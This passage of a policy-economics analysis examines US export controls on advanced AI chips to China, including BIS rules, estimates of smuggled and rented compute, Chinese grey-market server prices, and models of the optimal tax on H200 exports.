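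The tax would have brought A's government 8. Under the ban B pays the same 8, but the money goes to smugglers and brokers, and some of it pays for shell companies, detours and the risk of prison. Taiwanese prosecutors allege that a group made about $21 million, or about $280,000 a server, by sending 74 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips to Chinese customers, according to 世界新聞網's *中國網紅秀Nvidia禁售伺服器 喊價300萬元 比美國貴5倍*, a Chinese-language news report. The same report describes gold traders, former bitcoin miners and beauty-salon owners joining the trade.

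A shortage also hurts B more when middlemen collect a premium than when sellers keep to the list price. In the earlier rationing example, B bought 5 units of computing at the list price of 6 and hired 15 engineers with the rest of its budget. At a black-market price of 12 for the same 5 units, it could hire only 10 engineers, and its composite effort would be 18 per cent lower.

### The rules since October 2022

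The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the chip controls. In October 2022 it restricted exports to China of advanced chips, supercomputer parts and chip-making equipment. Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls* links the rule to a speech by Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser. He rejected the old aim of staying a couple of generations ahead and said that America "must maintain as large of a lead as possible".

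The 2022 rule covered only chips that were fast both at processing and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia therefore designed two chips for China, the A800 and H800, that processed data about as fast as its best chips but exchanged it more slowly. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese customers bought nearly 240,000 of them in about a year. For those buyers, the ban was equivalent to a small price increase.

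BIS closed this gap in October 2023. It dropped the data-exchange test and added a limit on performance density, so that buyers could not get the same power by combining many smaller chips, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023). It also began to require licences for sales to Chinese companies' foreign branches, a requirement it repeated in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). Nvidia responded with the weaker H20. By the time Washington restricted that chip too, in April 2025, China had imported almost $18 billion worth, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Those chips had the processing power of about 220,000 H100s, or about $80,000 per H100-equivalent, although the H20 is better at running finished models than this measure suggests.

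In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a much broader rule. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) says it required licences worldwide, with exemptions for 18 allies and caps for many other countries. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* says this allowed data centres to multiply in countries such as Singapore and rent computing to Chinese companies. In January 2026 BIS began to consider licences for the H200 case by case.

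BIS's rule of 16 November 2026 on rented chips, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world that will provide "a significant volume of computing power" to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold, given in National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), is equivalent to about 750 H100s according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence. The requirement exempts the recommender systems of online shops and social media.

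The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of smuggling. American companies buying the chips are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. The rule rescinds the global rule of January 2025, which BIS says "has never been enforced".

BIS calls the control on rented computing a logical extension of existing controls. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had advised that selling computing capacity as a service was outside its export rules. BIS had also supported a bill to extend its powers, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation. That history could help anyone who challenges the rule in court.

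### How much computing gets through

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so Epoch AI combined two methods to estimate the total smuggled into China through 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

One method of estimating the number of smuggled chips starts with indictments and press investigations, which allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted from legal supply chains. Epoch AI lowers this figure to account for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then raises it to account for undiscovered cases. It assumes that investigators find between 10 and 80 per cent of diverted chips, most likely about a quarter. Its median estimate is 530,000 H100-equivalents.

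The other method multiplies the number of sellers in the Chinese market by the chips each sells in a year, then adds an allowance for chips that never pass through a visible seller. This gives a median of 700,000. The combined median is closer to the higher figure because both distributions have long upper tails, and averaging random draws from them raises the median.

Two cases account for about 90 per cent of the computing power in Epoch AI's main table of diversion cases. In one, American prosecutors accuse people connected with the server maker Supermicro of a scheme involving $2.5 billion of servers. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia found only about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites, but Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none of the missing 50,000 went to China.

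Trade figures offer a partial check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. If the missing $3 billion were all smuggled servers, priced as in the Supermicro case, it would amount to about 170,000 H100-equivalents. Cases documented in detail are far smaller. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit research group, traced 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million and university purchases worth $1.7 million, and believes these understate the total.

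ChinaTalk puts China's total, including rented chips, at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. This estimate adds up chips from every source. A colleague's separate estimate, based on the computing that Chinese models need for training and use, came to almost the same total. The agreement is encouraging, but both estimates rest on many guesses, and ChinaTalk claims only to be right within a factor of ten.

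| Source of computing | ChinaTalk's median, H100-equivalents | 90% range | Share of total | Share with Epoch AI's smuggling median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal foreign chips | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% | 15% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | 16% | 22% |
| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | 32% | 30% |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million | 36% | 34% |

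Epoch AI's smuggling estimate is higher mainly because it assumes that more of the chips were recent, powerful models. Epoch AI puts smuggled chips at about a third of China's computing, whereas the Institute for Progress puts them at 22 per cent, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips*. These figures are compatible because Epoch AI leaves out rented chips. If we add ChinaTalk's estimate of rented chips to the total, Epoch AI's smuggling estimate of 660,000 also comes to 22 per cent.

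Estimates of the rented share of China's total computing differ. The Institute for Progress puts it at 24 per cent, an analyst at Hutong Research at about 30 per cent, and ChinaTalk at 36 per cent. According to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*, the Institute for Progress expected Chinese companies to be renting about a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, roughly the amount that ChinaTalk thinks they already had. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, calculates that even a modest share of American cloud computing could be adding over 60 per cent to China's computing. ChinaTalk's estimate is close to this, because rented chips that make up 36 per cent of the total add 56 per cent to the chips inside China.

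ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large training runs, because of the delay in communicating over long distances. That objection seems weak if all the training chips are in one data centre, since their distance from the engineers then matters little. Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat, also expects the loss of rented chips to delay one of its future models.

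Epoch AI gives the manufacturer's price in six cases of chips diverted to China. The price works out at roughly $15,000 to $25,000 per H100-equivalent in five of them and $37,500 in the sixth. Resale prices could be 1.5 to 2 times as high. At the median estimate of the quantity smuggled and the prices in the first five cases, Chinese buyers would have paid middlemen about $5 billion to $17 billion on top of what manufacturers received. A US tax that raised prices to the same level would have sent that money to the Treasury.

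### What chips cost in China

The clearest price comparison is for a server with eight B300s, which buyers in both the United States and China want. The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*, which carries a Reuters report, gives the prices for late 2025 and April 2026. Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China’s Grey Market* (2026) gives the latest prices, citing the South China Morning Post.

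| | Price in China | Price in the United States | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 4 million yuan (about $590,000) | about $500,000 | 1.2 |
| April 2026 | 7 million yuan (about $1 million) | about $550,000 | 1.8 |
| Late November 2026 | 22 million yuan (about $3 million) | $770,000–1.2 million | 2.5–3.9 |

The Chinese price of Nvidia's restricted AI servers is an estimated 2.5 to 3.9 times the American one. Some reports put it at more than five times. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's restricted AI servers advertised for $3 million in China*, for example, compares $3 million with $550,000, the American price in April, but American prices have risen since.

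Most of the price rise in China came before the November rule. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) already gave a black-market price of $2.8 million on 9 November. In April, traders told Reuters that the causes were strong Chinese demand and scarcity after the prosecution of Supermicro's co-founder in March.

*Indexes Edge Up for Two Cards; H200 Rental at 98,000*, from the price-reporting company Shanghai Metals Market (SMM), lists high-end servers at $1.1 million to $1.55 million in Hong Kong and about $2 million to $2.5 million in neighbouring Shenzhen. SMM does not name the chips, and the machines may differ, but getting a server across the border into mainland China seems to add a great deal to its price.

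All these prices are uncertain. Most are asking prices, and SMM's *A100 monthly rental prices catch up on October 9* (2026) notes that no confirmed sales back its quotes for complete high-end servers. Some online offers may be scams. A broker who flew to Shenzhen to find B300s met 40 or 50 middlemen in the lobby and no one else. Smuggled servers also come without Nvidia's support, so they are worth less than the same machines in America.

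Older chips provide much more processing power for the money in China than newer ones. In September an H100 server in Shanghai cost about 3.2 million yuan, or $59,000 per H100 at 6.8 yuan to the dollar. If a B300 does the work of 2.5 H100s, a B300 server that costs $3 million in China works out at $150,000 per H100-equivalent, compared with $38,000 to $60,000 in America. A Chinese laboratory that buys H100s therefore pays roughly 1 to 1.5 times the American price for the same processing power, though it uses more electricity and the supply of H100s is limited.

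Rents differ even less. The table converts monthly rents per server into hourly rents per chip, assuming eight chips per server. The price for an H100 outside China comes from 中财网's *B200租金暴涨94% AI算力荒延续* (2026), a Chinese financial news report that gives the price in dollars without naming a country.

| Chip and contract | Place and date | Rent per chip-hour | Rent per H100-equivalent-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
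| H100, one year | China, October 2026 | $2.22 | $2.22 |
| H200, five years | China, October 2026 | $3.37 | $3.37 |
| Huawei 910C | China, September 2026 | $1.66 | $2.16 |
| H100, one year | probably outside China, June 2026 | $2.35 | $2.35 |
| B300 | United States, November 2026 | $7.19 | $2.88 |

The contracts and dates don't match exactly, but they are no evidence that renting computing power costs three times as much in China. Access to foreign data centres probably explains much of this. As long as Chinese laboratories could rent chips in Malaysia at world prices, owners of chips in China could not charge much more.

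Freedom Bunker calculates that the $3 million spent on a server would rent eight B300s in America for about six years. Some buyers may still pay that much because they expect rents to rise, or because they need the machine in China, perhaps if they can't send their data abroad. To recover $3 million over four years, an owner would have to charge about $10.70 per chip-hour before electricity, about 50% more than the American rent. Chinese rents are already rising. Around Beijing, the monthly rent for an H100 server rose from 65,000 yuan in June to 96,000 in November, according to 中财网's *AI算力持续短缺 算力租赁行业量价齐升* (2026).

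### What the price wedge does to the odds

In the earlier odds formula, multiplying the rival's chip price by $t$ divides its odds by $t^{\alpha_{\text{chips}}}$. If chips have a weight of ½, the B300 price ratios of 2.5 to 3.9 divide China's odds by 1.6 to 2.0. Weights from ¼ to ¾ give a wider range of 1.3 to 2.8. At the rents from before November, the formula gives almost no change in China's odds.

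The B300 ratio overstates the price gap because most Chinese computing comes from cheaper sources. Suppose B smuggles 22 per cent of its computing at three times A's price and gets the rest at A's price, but can't get any more at that lower price. With equal weights and fixed budgets, B's chance of winning drops from 50 to 44 per cent. If all its computing cost three times as much, its chance would drop to 37 per cent.

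The true effect is probably larger than in the first case, since China's legal H20s were also expensive for their processing power. But using street prices instead of rents changes the answer about as much as the unmeasured influence weight does, so better price data alone would not settle how much the controls reduce China's chances.

The effect of the November rule can also be estimated from quantities. If the rule cut off all large-scale renting, China would lose between 24 and 36 per cent of its computing. The next table assumes a loss of one third and shows the equivalent rise in chip prices for different values of σ, the elasticity of substitution between chips and engineers. It also assumes a fixed budget, equal weights for the two inputs and equal prices for them before the rule.

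| σ | Tax that would cut purchases by a third | B's odds divided by |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 24% | 1.10 |
| 1 | 50% | 1.22 |
| near 0 | 100% | 1.50 |

If B can easily replace chips with engineers, even a small tax makes it buy far fewer chips, so a ban that removes a third of B's chips is equivalent to a small tax. If B needs a chip for every engineer, it will pay much more before giving up any chips.

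The actual loss will probably be smaller at first, because BIS can grant licences, small customers can keep renting, and existing providers have until February 2027 to get a licence. The loss could grow later, because the rule could also block expected growth in rentals. Before the rule, the Institute for Progress expected the computing power that Chinese companies could rent abroad to rise from 1 million to 2.8 million H100-equivalents during 2027.

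### The first weeks of the November rule

Prices have moved as the model predicts. One reseller said Chinese B300 rents had risen by nearly 10 per cent since mid-November, while American rents fell by 7 per cent from their October level. Together these changes raise the ratio of Chinese to American rents by about 18 per cent, which divides China's odds by 1.09 if chips have a weight of ½.

Some of the computing that Chinese companies lose may end up with their American rivals. Stan (2026) reports in *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* that thousands of B300s went up for sale after the rule. If these sales make chips cheaper for American laboratories, China's odds fall even when Chinese prices don't change.

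Chinese companies quickly warned of setbacks. The Straits Times reports that Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that reduced access could lengthen development of a future version of its Hunyuan model. "It sets everyone back in China," he said. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might lower its long-term target for expanding its data centres. Bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that would serve TikTok's owner, ByteDance.

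Korea JoongAng Daily also reports that Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models, gave up a $150 million lease of data-centre capacity in Indonesia. Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but might now release it in early 2027 or later. The rule took effect only on 19 November, so it may not be the main reason for the delay, and any company running late could conveniently blame it. The cancelled lease and the paused loan are stronger evidence than the delay, because they are specific decisions about overseas computing.

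Suppliers have gone further than the rule requires. Nvidia told its partners to stop shipping servers to four South-east Asian countries, and some distributors reportedly refuse to sell to any company that rents computing to Chinese customers, even in small amounts. Turning away a legal customer may be safer than checking who owns it if a supplier is worried about losing access to Nvidia chips. The rule could therefore be equivalent to a larger price increase than its text implies.

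The controls probably hurt small Chinese laboratories most. Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu have data centres in China, while start-ups such as Moonshot may have to rent from them. National averages don't show this difference. If the controls concentrate Chinese computing in a few large companies, the best-equipped Chinese laboratory could be hurt much less than the country as a whole.

### Whether the controls work

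*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip*, published by the British think tank Chatham House in April 2026, argues that chip controls alone would largely fail to slow China, because smuggling is hard to stop and developers can get more out of weaker hardware by improving their algorithms. The Hudson Institute, an American think tank, stresses how much frontier AI depends on computing and cites an estimate that Huawei would produce only 1 or 2 per cent as much advanced computing capacity as the United States in 2026.

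Hudson's figure is consistent with ChinaTalk's estimate that China has about 14 per cent of the world's AI computing, because Hudson counts only one year's production by one Chinese company, while ChinaTalk includes everything Chinese companies have accumulated, including American chips and rented ones. The gap between the two figures shows how much China has relied on imports, smuggling and foreign data centres. The November rule could cut some of that supply.

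Street prices are also evidence in the dispute. If smugglers could easily supply everyone in China who wanted a B300, its price there would stay close to the American price plus the cost of smuggling it. In late 2025 the Chinese price was only about a fifth higher, which supported the view that the controls leaked badly. The gap had grown a great deal by November 2026. Rising world demand can't explain this by itself, because it would have raised the American price too, but a faster rise in Chinese demand might explain part of it.

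A high price shows that the controls make new chips scarce, but not that they greatly slow Chinese AI. How much they slow it depends on how far engineers and better algorithms can replace chips, which the available estimates of σ don't settle. Hudson's argument is strong if σ is well below 1, and Chatham House's is stronger if σ is above 1.

Other critics think the controls will backfire by sending customers to Chinese chipmakers. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia supplied 90 per cent of China's AI computing before the controls, and the Hutong analyst put its share of the Chinese market at 55 per cent in 2025. A ban protects Chinese chipmakers much as a tariff on foreign chips would. If larger sales help them improve, China's chip price will fall and the wedge will shrink.

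As with the Soviet air defences, the question is how much of this China would have done anyway. Shortly before the November rule, Reuters reported that Beijing was withholding approval for about 600,000 H200s to enter from Hong Kong, although Washington had begun to license sales of the chip. Beijing was already giving up American chips to support its own industry, so the new controls may have added less to that effort than the critics suggest.

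## The 25 per cent charge on H200 chips and the best size for such a tax

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China, with the US government taking 25 per cent. This replaced a ban on those sales with something close to a tax. Nvidia's faster chips stayed under the ban.

*US Review May Mean Advanced Nvidia AI Chip Sales to China* (2025), a Reuters report published by Newsmax, reports that Trump said the sales would keep American companies ahead by cutting demand for Chinese chips. Several officials, led by White House AI adviser David Sacks, argued that supplying American chips would discourage Huawei from redoubling its efforts to catch up. To have these effects, the charge has to be low enough that Chinese companies still buy the chips. A charge meant to raise money or weaken a rival could be much higher.

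### How the charge works

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that the bureau would refuse licences for the H200, AMD's similar MI325X, and weaker chips. Under the rule, sales to China must not delay American orders, and China and Macau together may receive at most half as many units of a product as American customers do. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before they go to China.

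The testing requirement also lets the government collect the charge. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the H200, so each chip enters the United States for testing and then leaves. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* describes the charge as an import duty on certain advanced chips that are not intended for use in the United States. Importers can often reclaim a duty when they re-export the goods, but EY's *US Section 232 proclamation imposes 25% tariff on certain semiconductors* (2026) notes that they can't reclaim this one. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which probably explains why the government taxes the chips as imports.

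A 25 per cent duty is smaller than a 25 per cent share of sales. If a chip costs 100 before the duty, the buyer pays 125 and the government gets 25, which is 20 per cent of what the buyer pays. The government would need a duty of about 33 per cent to collect a quarter of the buyer's payment.

### What China bought

Demand was strong at first. Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s by the end of 2025, according to The Business Times' *China approves first batch of Nvidia H200 chip imports*. A congressional committee revealed in November 2026 that chip companies had asked to ship 3.4 million chips to China from December to May, and that the Commerce Department had approved about 879,000. Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* reports that Nvidia and AMD each received permission to ship about 75,000 chips to ByteDance and the same number to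 Tencent.

Beijing was much less keen on the chips than the buyers were. In January Chinese customs officials told agents that H200s could not enter the country. Later that month Beijing cleared ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy more than 400,000 of them, but by May Nvidia had not delivered any. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* says buyers pulled back after guidance from the Chinese government. Officials reportedly worried about hidden vulnerabilities because the chips pass through American territory. Sending the chips through America to collect the charge may therefore have reduced sales more than the charge itself did.

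In July a senior American official told Congress that "very few" H200s had been shipped, the South China Morning Post reported. ByteDance and Tencent then received roughly 10,000 each. Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* explains that China's planning agency approves each purchase and makes companies keep most of their licensed chips outside the mainland, largely in Hong Kong. The stockpile there had reached about 600,000 by November.

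Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said it was no longer shipping them. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* adds that Nvidia has not said why, or whether the halt is permanent.

A 25 per cent duty on all $2.4 billion of those sales would have raised $600 million. The sales figure is hard to reconcile with the stockpile of 600,000 chips, because it works out at $4,000 a chip, roughly a tenth of the price per chip in H200 servers on China's unofficial market a year earlier. Nvidia may have recorded many of the sales in other quarters, or one of the figures may be wrong.

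### The best export tax

Alekseev and Lin derive the best export tax on a good that a rival's military uses. In their simplest model, two countries choose their trade taxes and defence budgets at the same time. Each values its households' consumption and the ratio of its military strength to its rival's.

Let America be side A and China side B, with defence budgets $M_A$ and $M_B$. China pays a price $P$ for an American chip, of which $T$ is tax. China's military buys a share μ of the chips. The elasticity of demand, ε, is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1 per cent.

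Suppose China spends 100 on American chips, and America raises the tax enough to lift the price by 1 per cent. America collects 1 more on the chips it still sells. China's military, which spends 100μ on them, can now buy less with its fixed budget, and its overall strength falls by $100\mu/M_B$ per cent. Only the ratio of the two militaries matters in the model, so America values this as much as an equal percentage gain in its own strength, which would cost it $\mu M_A/M_B$. Against these gains, America loses the tax on the ε per cent of sales that disappear. The gains and the loss balance when

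$$\frac{T}{P} = \frac{1 + \mu\,M_A/M_B}{\varepsilon}$$

With equal defence budgets, a military share of 0.2 and an elasticity of 4, the best tax is 1.2/4, or 30 per cent of the taxed price. At that level, raising the price by another 1 per cent would bring America revenue worth 1 per cent of sales and a security gain worth 0.2 per cent. It would also cut sales by 4 per cent, and losing the 30 per cent tax on those sales would cancel the combined gain of 1.2 per cent.

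The 1 in the formula reflects market power, not security. A country that is the main seller of a good can make foreigners pay more for it, as a monopolist can. With an elasticity of 4, market power alone justifies taking 25 per cent of the taxed price, even if China's military never bought a chip.

### What elasticity would justify 25 per cent?

The answer depends on whether the charge takes 25 per cent of what the buyer pays, as Trump announced, or 20 per cent, as the duty does.

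| Military share of sales | American defence budget relative to China's | Elasticity that justifies a 25% share | Elasticity that justifies a 20% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.2 | equal | 4.8 | 6.0 |
| 0.2 | three times as large | 6.4 | 8.0 |

If demand is less elastic than the table shows, the charge is too low. The last row is closest to the actual budgets at market exchange rates. Purchasing-power rates suited the Cold War comparison but would be wrong here, because the formula depends on how much of China's military budget is spent on American chips, and China has to pay for those at market rates.

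Alekseev and Lin use the military share of 0.2 as an illustration for chips in general. They also assume that 10 cents of every dollar of exported chips come back to America inside imported electronics, which a tax would make more expensive. Subtracting this returning share from the numerator lowers the best tax in the example from 30 to 27.5 per cent. AI chips mostly stay in data centres, so the deduction for them should be smaller.

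More than 30 per cent of the chips in the approved licences were for companies on the Pentagon's list of alleged military-backed firms, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. Those companies include Tencent and Alibaba, whose businesses are largely civilian, so most of their chips probably would not serve the military. But Washington may count any advance in Chinese AI as a loss. In the contest between laboratories, every chip that B buys goes into the race, so μ is 1. With equal budgets, the best tax is then 2/ε, or half the taxed price at an elasticity of 4.

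Nobody appears to have measured the elasticity for H200s. For all computing together it may be quite low. Under the multiplicative formula, B spends the same amount on computing at any price, so the elasticity is 1. The tax formula then gives a tax of 120 per cent of the price that includes it, which is impossible, and America would gain from every further rise in price. Alekseev and Lin point out that a government that can choose only between free trade and a ban may prefer the ban when the best tax is high enough.

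Demand for a single chip is more elastic, because buyers can switch to something else. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 cards, which are weaker but comply with the export rules. The order is worth more than $35 billion at list price, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. The companies could also rent chips abroad until the November rule restricted this. The best tax on the H200 rises as Washington closes off such alternatives.

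### Nvidia's markup and Beijing's limits

In Alekseev and Lin's model, chips sell for what they cost to make, so without a tax America earns nothing on foreign sales. But Nvidia already charges far more than cost. Its gross margin in the latest quarter was 74.8 per cent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. If the H200 has the same margin, a chip that sells for 100 costs about 25 to make.

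With the duty, the buyer pays 125 for every 100 Nvidia charges, and Nvidia and the government together receive 100 more than the chip cost to make. If America counts Nvidia's profit as its own gain, its total markup is 80 per cent of the taxed price. With equal budgets and a military share of 0.2, that markup is the best size only if the elasticity is 1.5. At 1.6, Nvidia's own markup is already the best size, so the best duty is zero. Above 1.6, America would gain if Nvidia's price were lower.

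This calculation assumes that Nvidia can make extra chips for China. If each H200 sold to China would otherwise have gone to an American buyer for 100, selling it to China costs America 100, and the elasticity that justifies the duty goes back to 6. The condition that exports must not delay American orders is meant to prevent this diversion. The answer therefore depends heavily on how much spare capacity Nvidia and TSMC have. Not all of Nvidia's margin is an American gain, because Nvidia has to pay for research out of it and some of the company's shareholders are foreign.

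Beijing's limits on imports raise the best charge. If Beijing admits a fixed number of H200s, a higher American charge does not reduce sales until the price reaches the level at which Chinese companies would want only that number, called the virtual price. At the end of October, an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan, or about $900,000, on the unofficial market. CNA's source said this was about three times the price a year earlier.

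A company with permission to import H200s at the official price may thus get them for much less than they are worth in China. If the price before duty is 100 and the virtual price is 250, Washington could raise its duty from 25 to 150 without losing a sale, and would then take 60 per cent of what the buyer pays. But Nvidia might raise its own price first, and Beijing might respond to a higher duty by admitting fewer chips.

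### What winning is worth

Alekseev and Lin also try to measure how much America would gain from hurting China's military. They extend their model to the United States, China and the rest of the world, using data for 2018 and Tullock's formula to determine the outcome of a possible conflict. They then calculate how valuable the prize must be to explain each country's defence spending. If governments choose sensibly, the last dollar they give the military does as much good as a dollar left to households.

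The contest equation from earlier, $M_A = \alpha v\,p_A p_B$, can be used to estimate the value of the prize, $v$. Alekseev and Lin estimate the exponent α at about 0.5 from how Western military spending responded to changes in Eastern spending since 1950. American military spending was 3.3 per cent of GDP, so at even odds the prize would be worth 3.3/(0.5 × 0.25), or about 26 per cent of a year's GDP. Allowing for the effect of military spending on wages and prices raises this estimate to 36 per cent.

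The headline estimate is far larger, at 2.5 times American GDP, because it also counts the weapons that each side already owns. Another year's spending adds proportionally little to the strength of a military with a large stockpile, so a government that still spends the money must value winning very highly. Counting only each country's own stockpile gives 1.8 times GDP, and adding its allies' weapons and budgets gives 2.5. The estimate ranges from about a third of GDP to 2.5 times GDP, depending on how one counts existing weapons.

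In the model, the best American export taxes improve the ratio of American to Chinese military strength by only 1.7 per cent. Shipping goods through third countries more than halves the effect of trade taxes. If China's government can raise taxes to protect its military budget, the improvement drops to 0.3 per cent, and Chinese households bear more of the cost. Domestic industrial policy, which moves resources from export industries to defence industries, improves the ratio by 11 per cent. Alekseev and Lin describe industrial policy as five times as effective as trade policy.

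With an exponent of 0.5 and no stockpiles, a 1.7 per cent improvement would raise America's chance of winning an even contest from 50 to 50.2 per cent. An 11 per cent improvement would raise it to 51.3 per cent.

Industrial policy does better than export taxes in the model because countries make most of their military equipment at home, so a tax on foreign parts applies to only a small share of the cost. Chinese AI depends much more on imports, so an export tax on chips could affect it much more than export taxes in general affect China's military.

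### When today's tax trains tomorrow's competitor

The calculations so far use a fixed elasticity. It will probably rise as Chinese chips improve, since buyers will find it easier to replace American ones. If it rises from 4 to 6, the best tax in the example falls from 30 to 20 per cent of the taxed price. If the elasticity would rise whatever the tax, America should charge 30 per cent while it is still 4.

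The argument for charging less is that the tax may itself speed up the change. When American chips become dearer, Chinese makers sell more, and they learn by producing. Their costs fall and their chips become more reliable, so America sells less in later years. In a model with two periods, the best tax in the first is

$$\frac{T_1}{P_1} = \frac{1 + \mu\,M_A/M_B - L}{\varepsilon_1}$$

where $L$ is what America loses in the second period when it raises the price by 1 per cent in the first, measured as a percentage of its first-period sales.

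The size of $L$ depends on a chain of effects. Suppose, using invented numbers, that China spends 100 on American chips and 150 on Chinese ones in each period, and that the elasticity rises from 4 to 6. Defence budgets are equal, and the military buys a fifth of each kind of chip. Each doubling of Chinese makers' accumulated output cuts their costs and prices by 20 per cent.

- A 1 per cent rise in the American price today makes Chinese makers sell 2 per cent more. If half of their experience comes from this period, they gain 1 per cent more experience, which makes their chips 0.32 per cent cheaper in the next period.
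- If American sales fall by 3 per cent for every 1 per cent cut in Chinese prices, America loses 0.96 per cent of its later sales. It would have collected a tax of 20 per cent on these, so it loses 0.19.
- China's military spends 30 on Chinese chips and now pays 0.32 per cent less for them. This costs America another 0.10 in security.

$L$ is therefore 0.29, and the best tax today falls from 30 to 23 per cent of the taxed price. If the second period lasts three times as long as the first, $L$ rises to 0.86 and the best tax falls to 8 per cent. If it lasts more than about four times as long, America should subsidise its chip exports.

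But $L$ is zero if Chinese makers cannot produce more when demand rises and gain nothing else from it. It is also zero if they will improve at the same speed whatever Nvidia charges. In both cases the best tax stays at 30 per cent, so people who think China can never catch up and people who think it certainly will should agree on a high charge now. A low charge makes sense only if American prices affect how fast Chinese makers learn.

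### Would cheaper H200s hold Huawei back?

The most specific figure for Huawei's output comes from a leaked transcript of a May 2026 meeting between DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and investors. DeepSeek has not confirmed that the transcript is genuine. According to Tom's Hardware, Liang put Huawei's total capacity at roughly 750,000 AI chips this year. If all of them performed like the Ascend 910C, they would match the processing power of about 570,000 H100s, slightly less than that of the 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong.

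Chinese makers have gained a large share of their home market since the controls began, but estimates of that share measure different things. Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors this year that its share in China had fallen from 95 per cent to zero. The Hutong analyst cited earlier put Nvidia's share at 55 per cent in 2025, which would leave at most 45 per cent for Chinese makers. Nvidia's sales of $2.4 billion in the October quarter show that its share did not stay at zero. ChinaTalk's figures suggest that Chinese chips provide about half of all the computing power now in China.

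The transcript also suggests that Huawei can sell everything it makes. Liang reportedly wanted 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model but received an allocation of 16,000. If Huawei has many more orders than chips, a Chinese company that buys H200s leaves more Huawei chips for other buyers. Huawei would still make as many chips and gain the same manufacturing experience.

Higher prices could still give Huawei more money to expand, but expansion also needs equipment that American rules restrict. Chinese companies also find it harder to have chips made abroad. The November rule requires a licence when they hire foreign manufacturers to make advanced chips, and TSMC and Samsung paused some shipments to Chinese customers, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*.

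The effect on Huawei's software is a stronger argument for selling H200s. Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek repeatedly failed to train its R2 model on Huawei chips and went back to Nvidia chips for training, while using Huawei's to run finished models. Each failed attempt can help Huawei find and fix problems in its software. A laboratory with plenty of H200s has little reason to keep trying, so Huawei loses a demanding customer even if it sells just as many chips.

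Beijing's policies weaken this argument, though. In July The Information, a technology publication, reported that Chinese officials would let companies buy a limited number of H200s for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000, but wanted them to favour Chinese processors for running models. Beijing has also barred state-funded data centres from using foreign AI chips, and has discussed requiring companies to buy some domestic chips in return for permission to import. These policies keep a large market for Huawei whatever the price of American chips, while laboratories still get Nvidia chips for the work that Huawei's do badly.

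Beijing's reluctance also suggests that its officials take Sacks's argument seriously. They are probably holding back chips that their companies want because they think imports would hurt Chinese chipmakers. But if Beijing can limit imports whenever it likes, a low American price can't create the dependence that Sacks and others want.

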